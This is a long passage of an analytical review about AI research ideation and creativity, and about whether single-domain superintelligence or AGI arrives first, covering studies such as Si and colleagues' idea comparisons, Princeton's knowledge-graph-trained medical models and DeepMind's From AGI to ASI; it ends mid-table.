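Ordinary research ideas are easier to study than scientific revolutions. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto made the first large comparison of AI and human research ideas in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They paid 49 specialists in language technology to write one idea each, and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate ideas on the same seven topics. A language model put all the proposals into a uniform style, and 79 specialists rated them without knowing which came from AI. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas, but scored slightly lower for feasibility.

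The human ideas were not the specialists' best. Most participants thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of all their ideas. Only about 200 of the 4,000 candidate ideas that the AI system generated on each topic were distinct.

The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested how well the ideas worked. The team randomly assigned human and AI ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts reviewed the papers blind. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

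This reversal is much less certain than the larger fall, because there were about 20 projects on each side. But the fall is a reason to distrust any study that rates only proposals, including Tong and colleagues' study of scientific taste. A proposal can look original because its author missed the reason nobody had tried it, and that reason tends to appear once somebody does. Both studies used models that are now old. Current models are much better at checking whether an idea will work, at least when they can write code and test it.

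AI can also make a group's ideas less varied even when it makes each idea more novel. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Every idea was unique among people working without AI, but 94% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT shared concepts with others, and nine of these people independently called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Another study found that each ChatGPT user's ideas were about as varied as those of someone using another tool, but that ideas were less varied across the group of ChatGPT users, because everyone was drawing on the same model.

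A scientific field benefits when different people pursue different ideas. Ten good proposals from a model may help one laboratory, but if a thousand laboratories use that model, they may all get the same ten. Youngblood and colleagues note that using several models, adding noise or combining a model with a search can recover some of the variety.

The originality of a model's output also depends on its user. Franceschelli and Musolesi point to a strong correlation between the creativity of a prompt and the creativity of the result, so part of the credit for an AI idea may belong to the person who wrote the prompt.

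### Conjectures and experiments

Computer programs have generated mathematical questions for about half a century. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat's program AM started from simple ideas about sets and rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Graffiti, which Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote in the 1980s, produced new conjectures about networks of points and lines. One was that the average distance between points is never more than the size of the largest set in which no two points are joined. In a ring of five points, for example, the average distance is 1.5 and the largest such set has two points. Fan Chung published a proof of this conjecture in 1988.

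To select interesting conjectures, Graffiti kept a new inequality only if it gave a tighter limit than all the earlier ones for at least one known example. A program can therefore pose questions that mathematicians consider worth answering, and can filter out dull ones. But Fajtlowicz chose the quantities that Graffiti compared. King (2026) says in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that the central difficulty, how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify, remains unsolved.

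Language models have a much larger stock of concepts. In early 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 simplified a series of expressions in theoretical physics, spotted a pattern and proposed a general formula. Another version of the model reached the same formula and proved it. Nobody had stated the formula before, so the AI created something, if only on a small scale, as well as solving a problem. Franceschelli and Musolesi count this as extrapolation, because the model extended a pattern without changing the terms of the problem.

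In laboratory science, the longest record belongs to the robots that Ross King and his colleagues built. Adam, the earlier of the two, studied which genes are responsible for particular enzymes in yeast. It worked in a loop:

1. It held background knowledge and competing hypotheses in a logical language.
2. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses.
3. It carried them out with laboratory robotics.
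4. It used the results to revise the probability of each hypothesis, then began again.

The choice in the second step matters because experiments are slow. Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely. An experiment that can only confirm or rule out one of them leaves an average of 2.5 possible, because three times out of four it rules out just that one. An experiment that splits them into two pairs and rules out one pair always leaves two.

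King credits Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. Its successor, Eve, screened possible drugs and became the model for today's self-driving laboratories, which use each result to select the next experiment. Both systems chose what to test next, but they used kinds of experiment that people had built into them and did not invent new ones.

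Software written by the physicist Mario Krenn came closer to invention. According to Scientific American, Krenn and his colleagues were looking for a way to create a particular kind of entanglement among photons, in which the particles share a single quantum state. His program simulated combinations of standard optical parts and calculated what each arrangement would produce. It found workable layouts that the physicists had not thought of. But people had set the goal, and Krenn later extracted a general principle from one layout that had puzzled him.

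Youngblood and colleagues suggest that this may be a common way for AI to contribute to transformational creativity, which they consider the hardest kind for machines to achieve alone. AlphaGo, for instance, led professional Go players to reconsider which formations of stones are strong. In another experiment, researchers placed three AI agents in the first generation of a chain of human players. The agents introduced a strategy that only one person in 600 had found alone, and it persisted through four later all-human generations.

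King predicts that AI will automate Nobel-quality discoveries, and thinks progress is ahead of schedule for the 2050 target. He still thinks people are better at "the identification of questions that are important rather than merely tractable".

### Whole research projects

Autonomous research systems try to combine all these steps. In 2024 Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist, which proposed ideas in machine learning, wrote and ran the code, drafted a paper and reviewed it. A year later, one of three papers by its successor scored high enough to be accepted at a conference workshop, although workshops have lower standards than the main conference. Sakana withdrew the paper, as it had agreed.

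The results since then have been mixed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They are testing whether frontier agents can do open-ended AI research. They consider such tests essential evidence about whether AI could soon improve itself without people. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

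The rejections are good evidence that agents cannot yet do the whole job, but weaker evidence that they lack original ideas. A paper can be rejected because its idea is dull or because the agent tested a good idea badly. The gap between verifiable tasks and other tasks could also grow while AI improves rapidly at both, if it improves faster at the verifiable ones. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the tests with new models.

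Using AI reviewers instead of experts would make such tests cheaper, but Youngblood and colleagues describe a study of collaborative programming in which AI raters gave inflated scores and preferred AI work. Weak judges make creativity hard to measure and to teach, which is one reason why training improves solving more than creating.

The historian Mark Humphries reports a better result outside computer science. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (2026), he says that the model can research an open historical problem from beginning to end, forming its own hypotheses along the way. That is more than looking up an answer, but historians had already posed the problem, and this is a single success that a user chose to write about.

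### A question to rival the Riemann hypothesis

After AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, some people began asking why it had never posed a question as good. Hassabis said at MIT on 3 December that current systems still make basic mistakes and cannot come up with an original hypothesis like Riemann's, according to Huxiu's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026).

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström heard the objection from a colleague less than a week after news of the proof. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) accuses such critics of moving the goalposts, and imagines the colleague dismissing a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun as simple engineering. He also argues that AI "almost by definition" cannot meet the standard yet, because mathematicians take years to give a problem that much prestige, and the best models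 have been capable of independent research-level mathematics for less than a year.

The accusation is unfair to Wolf, who asked for new questions in March 2025 and said that proofs would not be enough. The argument about time is much stronger. Riemann mentioned his hypothesis almost in passing in 1859, saying he had stopped looking for a proof because he did not need one for his immediate purpose. David Hilbert included it in his famous list of problems 41 years later. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, published in 1866, went largely unnoticed until 1900.

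Great questions are sometimes recognized quickly. Stephen Cook set out the essentials of the P versus NP problem in 1971, and the next year Richard Karp showed that an efficient algorithm for any of 21 well-known problems would settle it. A great question from an AI model might also become famous within a year or two, but the lack of a famous one so far is only weak evidence that AI models can't ask them.

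Very few people would pass either test. Wolf estimates that science has one or two paradigm shifts a year. With about nine million researchers in the world, and if each shift had one author, a researcher's chance of producing one in a 40-year career would be between one in 110,000 and one in 225,000. Every physicist alive in 1911 had access to the knowledge that Hassabis's test allows, but only Einstein developed the physical theory of general relativity by 1915. Hilbert reached closely related equations at about the same time, after Einstein had explained the approach to him.

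Under Hassabis's definition of AGI, a single scientist like Einstein sets the standard, so a machine could equal nearly every scientist and still fall short. Comparing one model with one genius may also be misleading. Youngblood and colleagues observe that people often make major discoveries independently and at nearly the same time, which suggests that the state of a field matters as well as the individual. The fairest comparison might be between a research community and a large number of AI agents working for years.

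Few people revolutionize a field, but AI still has a better record of solving problems than of posing them. Hardly any mathematicians could settle the problems that AI settled in 2026, and nobody has yet pointed to an AI-posed question of similar importance. However, people who are great at solving problems are not always great at posing them, and companies have put far more effort into making models solve problems than into having them look for new ones.

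Smaller questions offer a quicker test because they do not need decades to become famous. Graph theorists took up Graffiti's conjectures within a few years, and specialists could take up questions from today's models as quickly. If mathematicians still work only on one another's questions after several years with models this capable, slow recognition will no longer be a good explanation for why they don't work on AI's.

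## What is the case that superintelligence in single domains comes first?

People who expect domain superintelligence first usually reason that it is easier to make AI outstanding at one kind of work than competent at nearly every kind. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, developed a version of this view in two reports for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A Princeton University group has since tried to build an AI specialist of this kind in medicine. Its small models outscore much larger ones on questions drawn from one body of medical facts, but nobody has shown that they outperform the best doctors.

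### Superhuman services

Drexler's first report, *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), separates the ability to solve problems from knowledge of the world. MDL stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest program that does a given job. Drexler proposed using powerful AI to produce a very capable but very compact learning system, because a compact program has little room for facts about people, money or politics. Its developers could teach it only what a particular task requires, such as the physics needed to design an engine. It might solve engineering problems better than any engineer and still know too little to pursue plans in the wider world.

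*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the second report, rejects the picture of advanced AI as a single mind. Drexler started from the way companies develop AI. They choose a task, train and test a system for it, and offer the system as a service. A translation system, for example, needs broad knowledge, but its job ends with the text in front of it. As AI takes over more of the research, new services appear faster, including one that develops further services. Drexler called this collection "comprehensive AI services". Together the services could do whatever a general agent could, including learn new tasks, although none of them would be a general agent. People could still build such an agent, but they would already have superhuman help with many kinds of work.

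Whether domain superintelligence comes first depends on how unevenly AI improves across domains. AGI arrives when AI matches a typical person in most domains, and domain superintelligence arrives when AI first overtakes the best experts in a major field. Suppose AI always takes ten years to get from matching a typical person in a domain to overtaking its best experts. If AI matched typical people in every domain in the same year, AGI would come ten years before any superintelligence. But if those dates were spread evenly over 30 years, AGI would arrive in year 15, five years after AI overtook the experts in the leading field.

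Developers can make progress more uneven by concentrating on one field. In 2019 most AI services came from separately trained systems, as Drexler assumed. Now a single language model translates, writes software and drafts letters, so improving one service often improves the others. Anyone who still expects specialised systems to come first has to explain what those systems gain from specialising.

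### From a graph of facts to an exam question

Dedhia and colleagues at Princeton argue that general models learn in the wrong order. Internet text, they say, mostly teaches a model surface knowledge of a field, whereas a student who works through a textbook learns the basic facts first and then how to combine them. They call the textbook approach "bottom-up" and use a knowledge graph to imitate it.

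A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple: a head, a relation and a tail. For example, (Paris, capital of, France) is a triple. The things it connects are the nodes of the graph, and the relation is an arrow from one node to another. A path is a chain of triples in which each one starts where the last one ended:

(*h*₀, *r*₁, *h*₁), (*h*₁, *r*₂, *h*₂), …, (*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ, *h*ₙ).

The number of triples, *n*, is the number of hops. Three hops lead from Marie Curie to the Sorbonne, where she studied, then to Paris and then to France.

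The group chose medicine because experts had already built the Unified Medical Language System, which treats "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI" as names for one concept. The graph combines disease facts from this system with a database of drugs and has 9,958 nodes and 44,561 arrows. In one of its paths, diabetes predisposes people to kidney disease, and kidney disease causes anaemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells. The second step occurs because damaged kidneys make too little erythropoietin, a hormone that prompts the body to produce red cells.

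A program turns paths like this into training material:

1. It picks a starting node, in this case diabetes.
2. It chooses a length of one, two or three hops and follows arrows at random, never returning to a node it has already visited.
3. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, writes a multiple-choice question with a short patient history and four options. The question has to connect the first node with the last without stating how they are related. For the diabetes path, it could describe a pale, tired woman who has had diabetes for 20 years and ask for the likeliest cause of her low red cell count. The kidney disease is what the reader has to work out.
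4. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, writes a reasoning trace, meaning a step-by-step explanation of the answer. It can see the path but has instructions not to mention it.
5. Gemini 2.0 Flash and another model, Qwen2.5-72B, each check that the answer and the trace follow from the path. The program keeps the question only if both approve.

Some nodes have far more connections than others and would dominate the questions if the program chose paths carelessly. It therefore favours starting nodes that it has rarely used. If node *i* has appeared *f*ᵢ times so far, the probability of starting there is

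*p*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ, where *w*ᵢ = 1 / (*f*ᵢ + 1).

The program is thus ten times as likely to start from a disease it has never used as from one it has used nine times. This gives rare conditions a larger share of the training than they would get from ordinary text.

The group produced 24,000 questions in this way and used them to fine-tune QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged, which took about 20 hours on eight Nvidia processors. To test whether longer paths helped, they made three versions, using the same amount of computing for each. They trained QwQ-Med-1 for 24 passes through 8,000 one-hop questions, QwQ-Med-2 for 12 passes through 16,000 questions of one or two hops, and QwQ-Med-3 for eight passes through all 24,000.

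### Better than larger models

To test the models, Dedhia and colleagues used the same method to write ICD-Bench, named after the International Classification of Diseases. It has 3,675 questions in 15 categories, such as cancers, infections and diseases of the ear. Each category has 100 two-hop questions, 100 three-hop, 30 four-hop and 15 five-hop. The training questions had no more than three hops, so the four-hop and five-hop questions test whether a model can build longer chains than it has practised.

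QwQ-Med-3 beat the open models by 10 to 20 percentage points and beat two leading proprietary models of the time, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The proprietary models were competitive on cancers and on diseases of the heart and lungs, which are common and often written about. QwQ-Med-3 gained most in less familiar areas, such as congenital abnormalities and disorders of the nervous system. With 8,000 questions in each case, training on three-hop paths worked better than on one-hop paths, and a mixture of lengths worked better still. Increasing the number of questions to 24,000 helped less than lengthening the paths.

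QwQ-Med-3 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro even though Gemini had written the explanations it learned from. Gemini was given the path when it wrote those explanations, but not when it took the test. QwQ-Med-3 could also answer each question up to 16 times and take a majority vote, while the proprietary models gave one answer. Voting accounts for only part of its lead over the open models, which could also vote, and it raised QwQ-Med-3's scores on other medical exams by just two or three points.

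Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, added reinforcement learning and used the graph to supply the reward. They started with Qwen3-14B, a model less than half the size of QwQ-32B. They first trained it to imitate the explanations for 19,660 questions, then let it attempt another 5,000 by itself. Each attempt earned

*R* = *R*(answer) + *R*(path).

The answer part is 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The path part depends on coverage *c*, the share of the words in the path's entities that also appear in the model's reasoning:

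*R*(path) = 1.2*c* + 0.3, with a maximum of 1.5.

The model gets the extra 0.3 only if it matches at least two of these words, and it loses some of the reward if it repeats itself. If each entity counts as one word, a model that mentions diabetes and anaemia but not kidney disease in its reasoning on the diabetes question has a coverage of two-thirds and earns 1.1 for the path. If its answer is also right, its total is 1.2.

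This reward for intermediate steps needs no human graders, so it could be useful in many fields. But a wrong answer whose reasoning names everything on the path earns 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, while a right answer reached by another route that names nothing on the path earns only 0.1. The reward also counts words that appear even if the reasoning doesn't connect them properly. It encourages the model to follow the graph's path, which helps as long as the graph is right and its route is the best one.

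The reward did improve the scores. Imitation alone, using all 24,660 questions, gave 75.95% on ICD-Bench, and the combination gave 83.62%. The gain was 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop ones. Kansal and Jha also report that their model did better on the longest chains than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were leading generalists when they ran the test. The smaller model also held its own against QwQ-Med-3 when both took a majority vote of 16 answers:

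| Difficulty of question | QwQ-Med-3 (32 billion parameters) | New model (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 96.75% | 94.23% |
| 2 | 83.79% | 85.63% |
| 3 | 79.33% | 80.33% |
| 4 | 70.56% | 71.50% |
| 5 (hardest) | 49.69% | 59.05% |

The new model's lead at the hardest level may be partly due to how the group defined difficulty. A question counts as hard if the original QwQ-32B usually gets it wrong. QwQ-Med-3 is based on QwQ-32B and may have inherited some of its weaknesses, whereas the new model is based on a different model.

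### Better than doctors?

Domain superintelligence in medicine means outperforming the best human doctors. The project's website invites visitors to try ICD-Bench questions, but neither paper reports how doctors score on them. The group originally called QwQ-Med-3 only a step towards medical superintelligence. In their later proposal, Belova and colleagues credit it with "expert-level reasoning". Without experts' scores, we can't tell whether that is true, because 84% could be far above or somewhat below what a good specialist would get.

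A comparison with doctors would also need a reliable answer key. AI models wrote and checked the questions, and the published procedure includes no review by doctors. One training question describes a 16-year-old girl with drooping eyelids, mild developmental delay and repeated respiratory infections, and asks what else her doctor would most likely find. The question is based on a chain of links from a rare syndrome to drooping eyelids, then to Turner syndrome, which can also cause them, and finally to elbows that angle outwards, which is the official answer. Another option, a webbed neck with short stature, is also typical of Turner syndrome, and the explanation given for choosing the elbows is that they are more common. A doctor could reasonably doubt that the girl's history points to Turner syndrome.

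Questions like this may be overrepresented at the hardest level, where the original QwQ-32B almost never gave the official answer in 16 attempts. Random guessing among four options would miss all 16 times only about 1% of the time, so the model's answers must have been skewed toward some other option. That option was presumably often wrong, but a model that correctly answered a question with a faulty key would have the same record.

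Because the training questions come from the same graph as the test, training also teaches a model which answers the graph supports. The group removed training questions whose whole path matched a test path or whose wording was too similar. They left partial overlaps because they wanted the model to learn individual facts and then combine them. The 24,000 questions average two hops each, which makes about 48,000 hops in a graph with 44,561 arrows. Even with many repeats, the model must have practised a large share of the facts that the test combines. Kansal and Jha say they used one graph for everything to keep training and evaluation consistent. That is sensible for testing whether a model can learn to combine facts, but much less suitable for comparing the model with generalists that had no such preparation.

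The number of hops may not measure depth of reasoning either. Dedhia and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the length of a question's path and the original model's ability to answer it. Kansal and Jha's model did best on five-hop questions, getting 89.33% of them right, which they take as a sign that it has learned to compose facts. That score is weaker evidence if questions with longer paths are no harder. Longer paths may even make questions easier, by giving the question writer more clues to put into the patient's history.

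Exams from outside the graph offer a fairer comparison. These are the scores for single answers:

| Exam | QwQ-32B, before training | QwQ-Med-3 | o4-mini, a generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing questions) | 85.6% | 82.7% | 94.0% |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 69.3% | 71.0% | 79.6% |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 71.0% | 76.0% | not reported |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 90.5% | 90.6% | 94.0% |

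The training raised scores on two of the exams, made almost no difference on one and lowered the score on the licensing questions. Dedhia and colleagues argue that such exams mostly test recall, while ICD-Bench tests reasoning. That may explain the small gains, but not why a generalist model from OpenAI scored higher on all three exams for which they report its results. A doctor also has to remember facts as well as combine them. Dedhia and colleagues attribute the proprietary models' lead to size, computing power and private data, the advantages that bottom-up training is supposed to make less important.

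QwQ-Med-3 also depended on general models at every stage. It started as a general model, and others wrote its questions, explained the answers and checked the results. This would be strong evidence against specialists coming first if those general models were AGI, but by most definitions they were not. The order could still be general models below human level, then superhuman specialists, then AGI. However, the dependence undermines the idea that specialists offer a route separate from general models. Each improvement in general models gives researchers better models to start from and train with, but it also raises the performance a specialist has to beat.

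The group has a financial interest in the outcome. Belova and colleagues declare patent applications on extracting knowledge graphs, using graphs to write training questions, and training models on those questions. This makes a test by outsiders more valuable, preferably one involving doctors and questions that did not come from the graph. It is no reason to reject the results, and the code for the reinforcement learning work is public.

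### Abstraction before generalisation

Belova and colleagues turn the medical work into a general programme. Their central claim is that abstraction has to come before generalisation. They use "abstraction" to mean an explicit set of concepts and rules for a field, such as a knowledge graph, a formal language or the laws of physics. A learner who has the abstraction can apply it to unfamiliar cases. They argue that developers train large language models to generalise directly from enormous amounts of text and hope that the abstractions will emerge. This would explain why models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, where people had already worked out precise languages, and are brittle elsewhere.

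Verifiers could also explain this pattern, since mathematics and programming have them and they make reinforcement learning effective. The two explanations are hard to separate because a formal language such as Lean supplies both exact concepts and a way to check proofs. Medicine could help to separate them, since it has good graphs of concepts but no automatic test of whether a diagnosis is right. In the medical experiments, though, the graph supplied both the concepts when the model learned by imitation and the reward afterward. The gain from adding the reward suggests that having the right concepts was not enough.

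Most fields have no graph as good as the medical one, so the Princeton group developed GraphMERT, a small model that extracts triples from text. It needs reliable documents and a seed graph that shows which relations matter in the field, and it records the sentence that supports each new triple. Making a specialist then involves collecting good documents, extracting a graph, generating questions from the graph and training a small model on those questions. People still have to provide the seed graph, GraphMERT cannot add new kinds of relation after training, and it needs another language model to help put the triples together. In law or engineering, someone would also have to find out whether a graph can capture what experts know. Much of a good lawyer's skill is seeing which facts are relevant, which may be hard to write down as triples.

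The best evidence that specialist systems can surpass human experts comes from outside the Princeton group. Belova and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's Alpha systems, including AlphaZero in board games and AlphaFold in protein structure. They say that in each project the developers built the structure of the domain into the system's environment, gave the system a precise objective with plenty of automatic feedback, and measured the results against an authoritative standard, such as the rules of Go or protein structures determined in laboratories.

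But each Alpha system covers one task or a few closely related ones. Predicting a protein's shape, for instance, is a small part of a biologist's work. The group accepts that this kind of success depends on turning a domain into a formal environment with a clear measure of progress, and that many real-world domains don't allow this. The Alpha systems therefore leave open whether specialized systems will reach superintelligence before general ones in fields as broad as medicine or law.

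### Societies of specialists

A specialist in one area is little help with problems that cross several. Belova and colleagues therefore want to combine many small specialists into what they call a society, borrowing the idea from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who described the mind as a society of simple agents. They also prefer small specialists because these use less energy and can run on a phone. A question about treating someone with diabetic kidney disease would go through four stages:

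1. A small general model, the orchestrator, works out what the user wants and asks for any missing details.
2. It splits the question into parts and sends them to specialists in diabetes, kidneys, the heart, drugs and clinical guidelines. The order matters, because the drug specialist can't judge a safe dose before the kidney specialist has assessed how well the kidneys work.
3. The specialists consult one another. The heart specialist might ask whether a proposed drug would raise the patient's blood pressure.
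4. A final stage combines the answers, looks for contradictions and checks the result against guidelines and known drug interactions. If the specialists still disagree, it can refer the case to a doctor.

When guidelines change, developers could replace one specialist model without retraining the rest. Mistakes would also be easier to trace, since each part of the answer would come from an identifiable model.

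However, combining specialists can compound their errors. If an answer depends on five specialists, each right 95% of the time and with independent errors, all five will be right only 77% of the time. The final check has to catch most of the remaining errors, which it can do only where good rules exist. The orchestrator can also fail. It has to recognise that a question about tiredness might concern the kidneys, even if it doesn't need to be able to treat kidney disease. Any collection of separate skills, such as Kilov's archipelago of experts, needs something to choose among them, and choosing well across all of medicine, or all of human work, takes a good deal of general understanding. Belova and colleagues describe the society in detail but have not built one on this scale, so nobody knows whether a small model could make these choices well enough.

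A society of specialist AI systems that covered enough tasks would count as AGI, because the usual definition doesn't require one large network. Its designers think it would make pursuing AGI in a single model pointless. The society's members would be superhuman in their own fields before there were enough of them to cover most tasks, so in this scenario domain superintelligence comes first almost by definition. However, the scenario doesn't specify how quickly people could assemble such a society, and a single general model might reach AGI first.

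### Are people general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv take the argument for specialisation further. They argue that AGI is a poor goal because the human intelligence it is modelled on is not general either. LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long criticised the idea that language models alone will lead to human-level intelligence.

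In their view, evolution made people good at what kept their ancestors alive, such as walking, seeing and planning, and people mistake this set of abilities for generality because they can't perceive what they are missing. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a programmer can now produce a much stronger player without great difficulty. Human standards are misleading here because Carlsen is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess.

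The researchers would replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI system could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. The researchers would measure progress by how quickly a system learns a new skill rather than by how many skills it has. They expect such systems to consist of varied, specialised parts and rely on world models, which predict the consequences of actions.

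Hassabis and Elon Musk had already objected to the claim that people are not general. According to the paper, they think the claim confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. Hassabis calls brains "extremely general" because, with enough time, memory and data, a brain could in principle learn anything a computer can compute. The four researchers answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

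A rough calculation supports the claim that a brain can represent only a tiny fraction of possible rules. Suppose a rule takes 60 yes-or-no facts and returns a yes or a no. The facts can be combined in 2^60 ways, or about 10^18, so there are about 2^(10^18) different rules. A brain that stored 10^15 bits could be in at most 2^(10^15) different states, so it could represent at most that many rules.

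Nearly all of those rules, though, are arbitrary lists of answers that no one would want to learn. Hassabis can accept the calculation and still call people general, because they can learn a very wide range of the things that matter to them. Typical people also meet the usual standard for AGI, whether or not they count as general, and what we call their ability does not affect when a machine will match it.

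The same problem affects the paper's mathematical argument for specialists, which relies on the "no free lunch" theorem that no learning method is best for every problem. If a program has seen the answers to some yes-or-no questions, and every possible pattern of answers is equally likely, no method will help it guess the next answer better than a coin toss. A method can succeed only by making assumptions that fit the problems it is used on. But real problems have a lot in common, and assumptions that suit physics often suit chemistry too. The theorem therefore rules out a learner that is best at everything imaginable, but not one that does very well across most human work.

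The researchers' practical argument is stronger. A system has limited capacity, and training it on several tasks can make it worse at each if the tasks require conflicting changes to its parameters, an effect known as negative transfer. The researchers also point out that some large models send each input to only a few specialised groups of parameters, so even apparently general systems gain from specialising internally. They acknowledge that training on several tasks can also help when the tasks share an underlying structure. Only experiments in each field can show which effect is larger, and in mathematics generalist systems have done very well.

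It is unclear whether SAI supports the domain-first order. The paper recommends building the strongest available specialists for science and medicine and combining them where necessary, which resembles the Princeton plan. But it defines SAI as a system that can learn to beat people at every human task, which requires enormous breadth. The researchers say their definition is closest to Chollet's, and that the main difference is that they don't call the ability to learn new skills general. A machine that met their standard would probably count as AGI under Chollet's definition.

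## What is the case that general intelligence comes first?

The case for expecting AGI before superintelligence rests partly on definitions. It also rests on evidence about how AI develops. What a system learns in one field may help it in others, general methods have usually beaten hand-built expertise, and much expert work requires broad knowledge. These are good reasons to expect general systems to outperform specialized ones eventually, but weaker reasons to expect AGI before domain superintelligence.

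### One scale for every machine

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, which first appeared in June 2026, gives the standard order its fullest recent statement. ASI stands for artificial general superintelligence. The paper places all AI systems on a continuum of general intelligence, with three landmarks:

- AGI reaches the median human level on most cognitive tasks.
- General superintelligence outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The comparison is with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time.
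- Universal AI is the theoretical limit. No computer could run it, but more and more powerful systems could approach it.

This bar for superintelligence is even higher than that of Bostrom, who compares a machine with the most gifted individuals. The 2010 rule is partly meant to stop the imaginary experts from building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

AlphaGo and AlphaFold do not count as superintelligent on this scale, because each is superhuman in only one domain. So general superintelligence cannot come before AGI, as with Bostrom's definition, but superintelligence in a single domain could.

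The paper also concedes that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, so the first AGI "will already be superhuman on many tasks". Even in DeepMind's account, then, some superhuman ability comes before AGI. But a task is much smaller than a field. A model can summarise a book faster than any person without being a better historian than the best historians. Someone who expects general intelligence first can accept this and still predict that AGI will arrive before AI surpasses the experts in any major field.

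### The Legg–Hutter measure

The continuum has a mathematical basis in a score that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Both are also among the DeepMind paper's 14 authors. An environment, in their sense, is anything that responds to an agent's actions and gives it rewards, such as a board game or a simulated laboratory. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ),

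where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. *V*(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

Suppose there were only five environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32.

| System | Performance in the five environments | Score |
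|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the third | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.5 in each | 0.484 |
| Poor generalist | 0.13 in each | 0.126 |
| Specialist in the simplest | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.500 |
| Perfect except in the simplest | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.469 |

The generalist scores almost four times as much as the specialist that performs perfectly in the third environment. Even a generalist that earns only 13% of the available reward scores slightly higher than that specialist. Breadth helps because perfection in one environment can never add more than that environment's weight to the score, and realistic environments have tiny weights. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect chess would add 2^−1000 to the score.

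But the last two rows show that the score favours simplicity as well as breadth. A system that has mastered only the simplest environment scores higher than both the generalist and a system that is perfect at everything else. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to judge intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects this justification. The exact weights also depend on the programming language used to measure the programs.

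Nobody can calculate the score exactly, either. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that it is computable only asymptotically. A program could get ever closer to the answer without finishing, which makes a practical test hard to build. *From AGI to ASI* therefore uses the score as a guide to thinking rather than as a test. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, doubts that there is anything to measure. He complains that people who talk about amounts of intelligence have never shown that it comes in amounts, and quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 admission that "intelligence is what the tests test". Even if he is right, we can still ask which comes first, because we can compare a machine with typical people and with experts in each field without adding up the results.

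The more serious limitation is that the score doesn't measure how easy a system is to build. AlphaFold has a low score, but that didn't delay its development. In theory, Universal AI, whose formal version is an agent called AIXI, has the highest possible average score across all environments, but *From AGI to ASI* notes that a more specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular set of tests. AIXI is certain to win only when the set is broad enough.

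### Four ways up from AGI

*From AGI to ASI* describes four pathways from AGI to general superintelligence. They can operate at the same time, and progress on one may speed up the others. Genewein, the paper's first author, covers the same four in his November essay.

| Pathway | How it would work | Main frictions | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Larger models, more data and more computing power | Good text may run out this decade; money, chips and energy may not keep up | Simulations, data that AI generates, more efficient algorithms |
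| New algorithms | Better memory, continual learning or a wholly new design | Breakthroughs are unpredictable, and research gets harder as a field matures | AI that helps with the research |
| Groups of agents | Many AGIs divide up work, as companies and markets do | Nobody understands such groups well; copies of one model may add little to one another; falsehoods can spread | Specialisation and better organisation |
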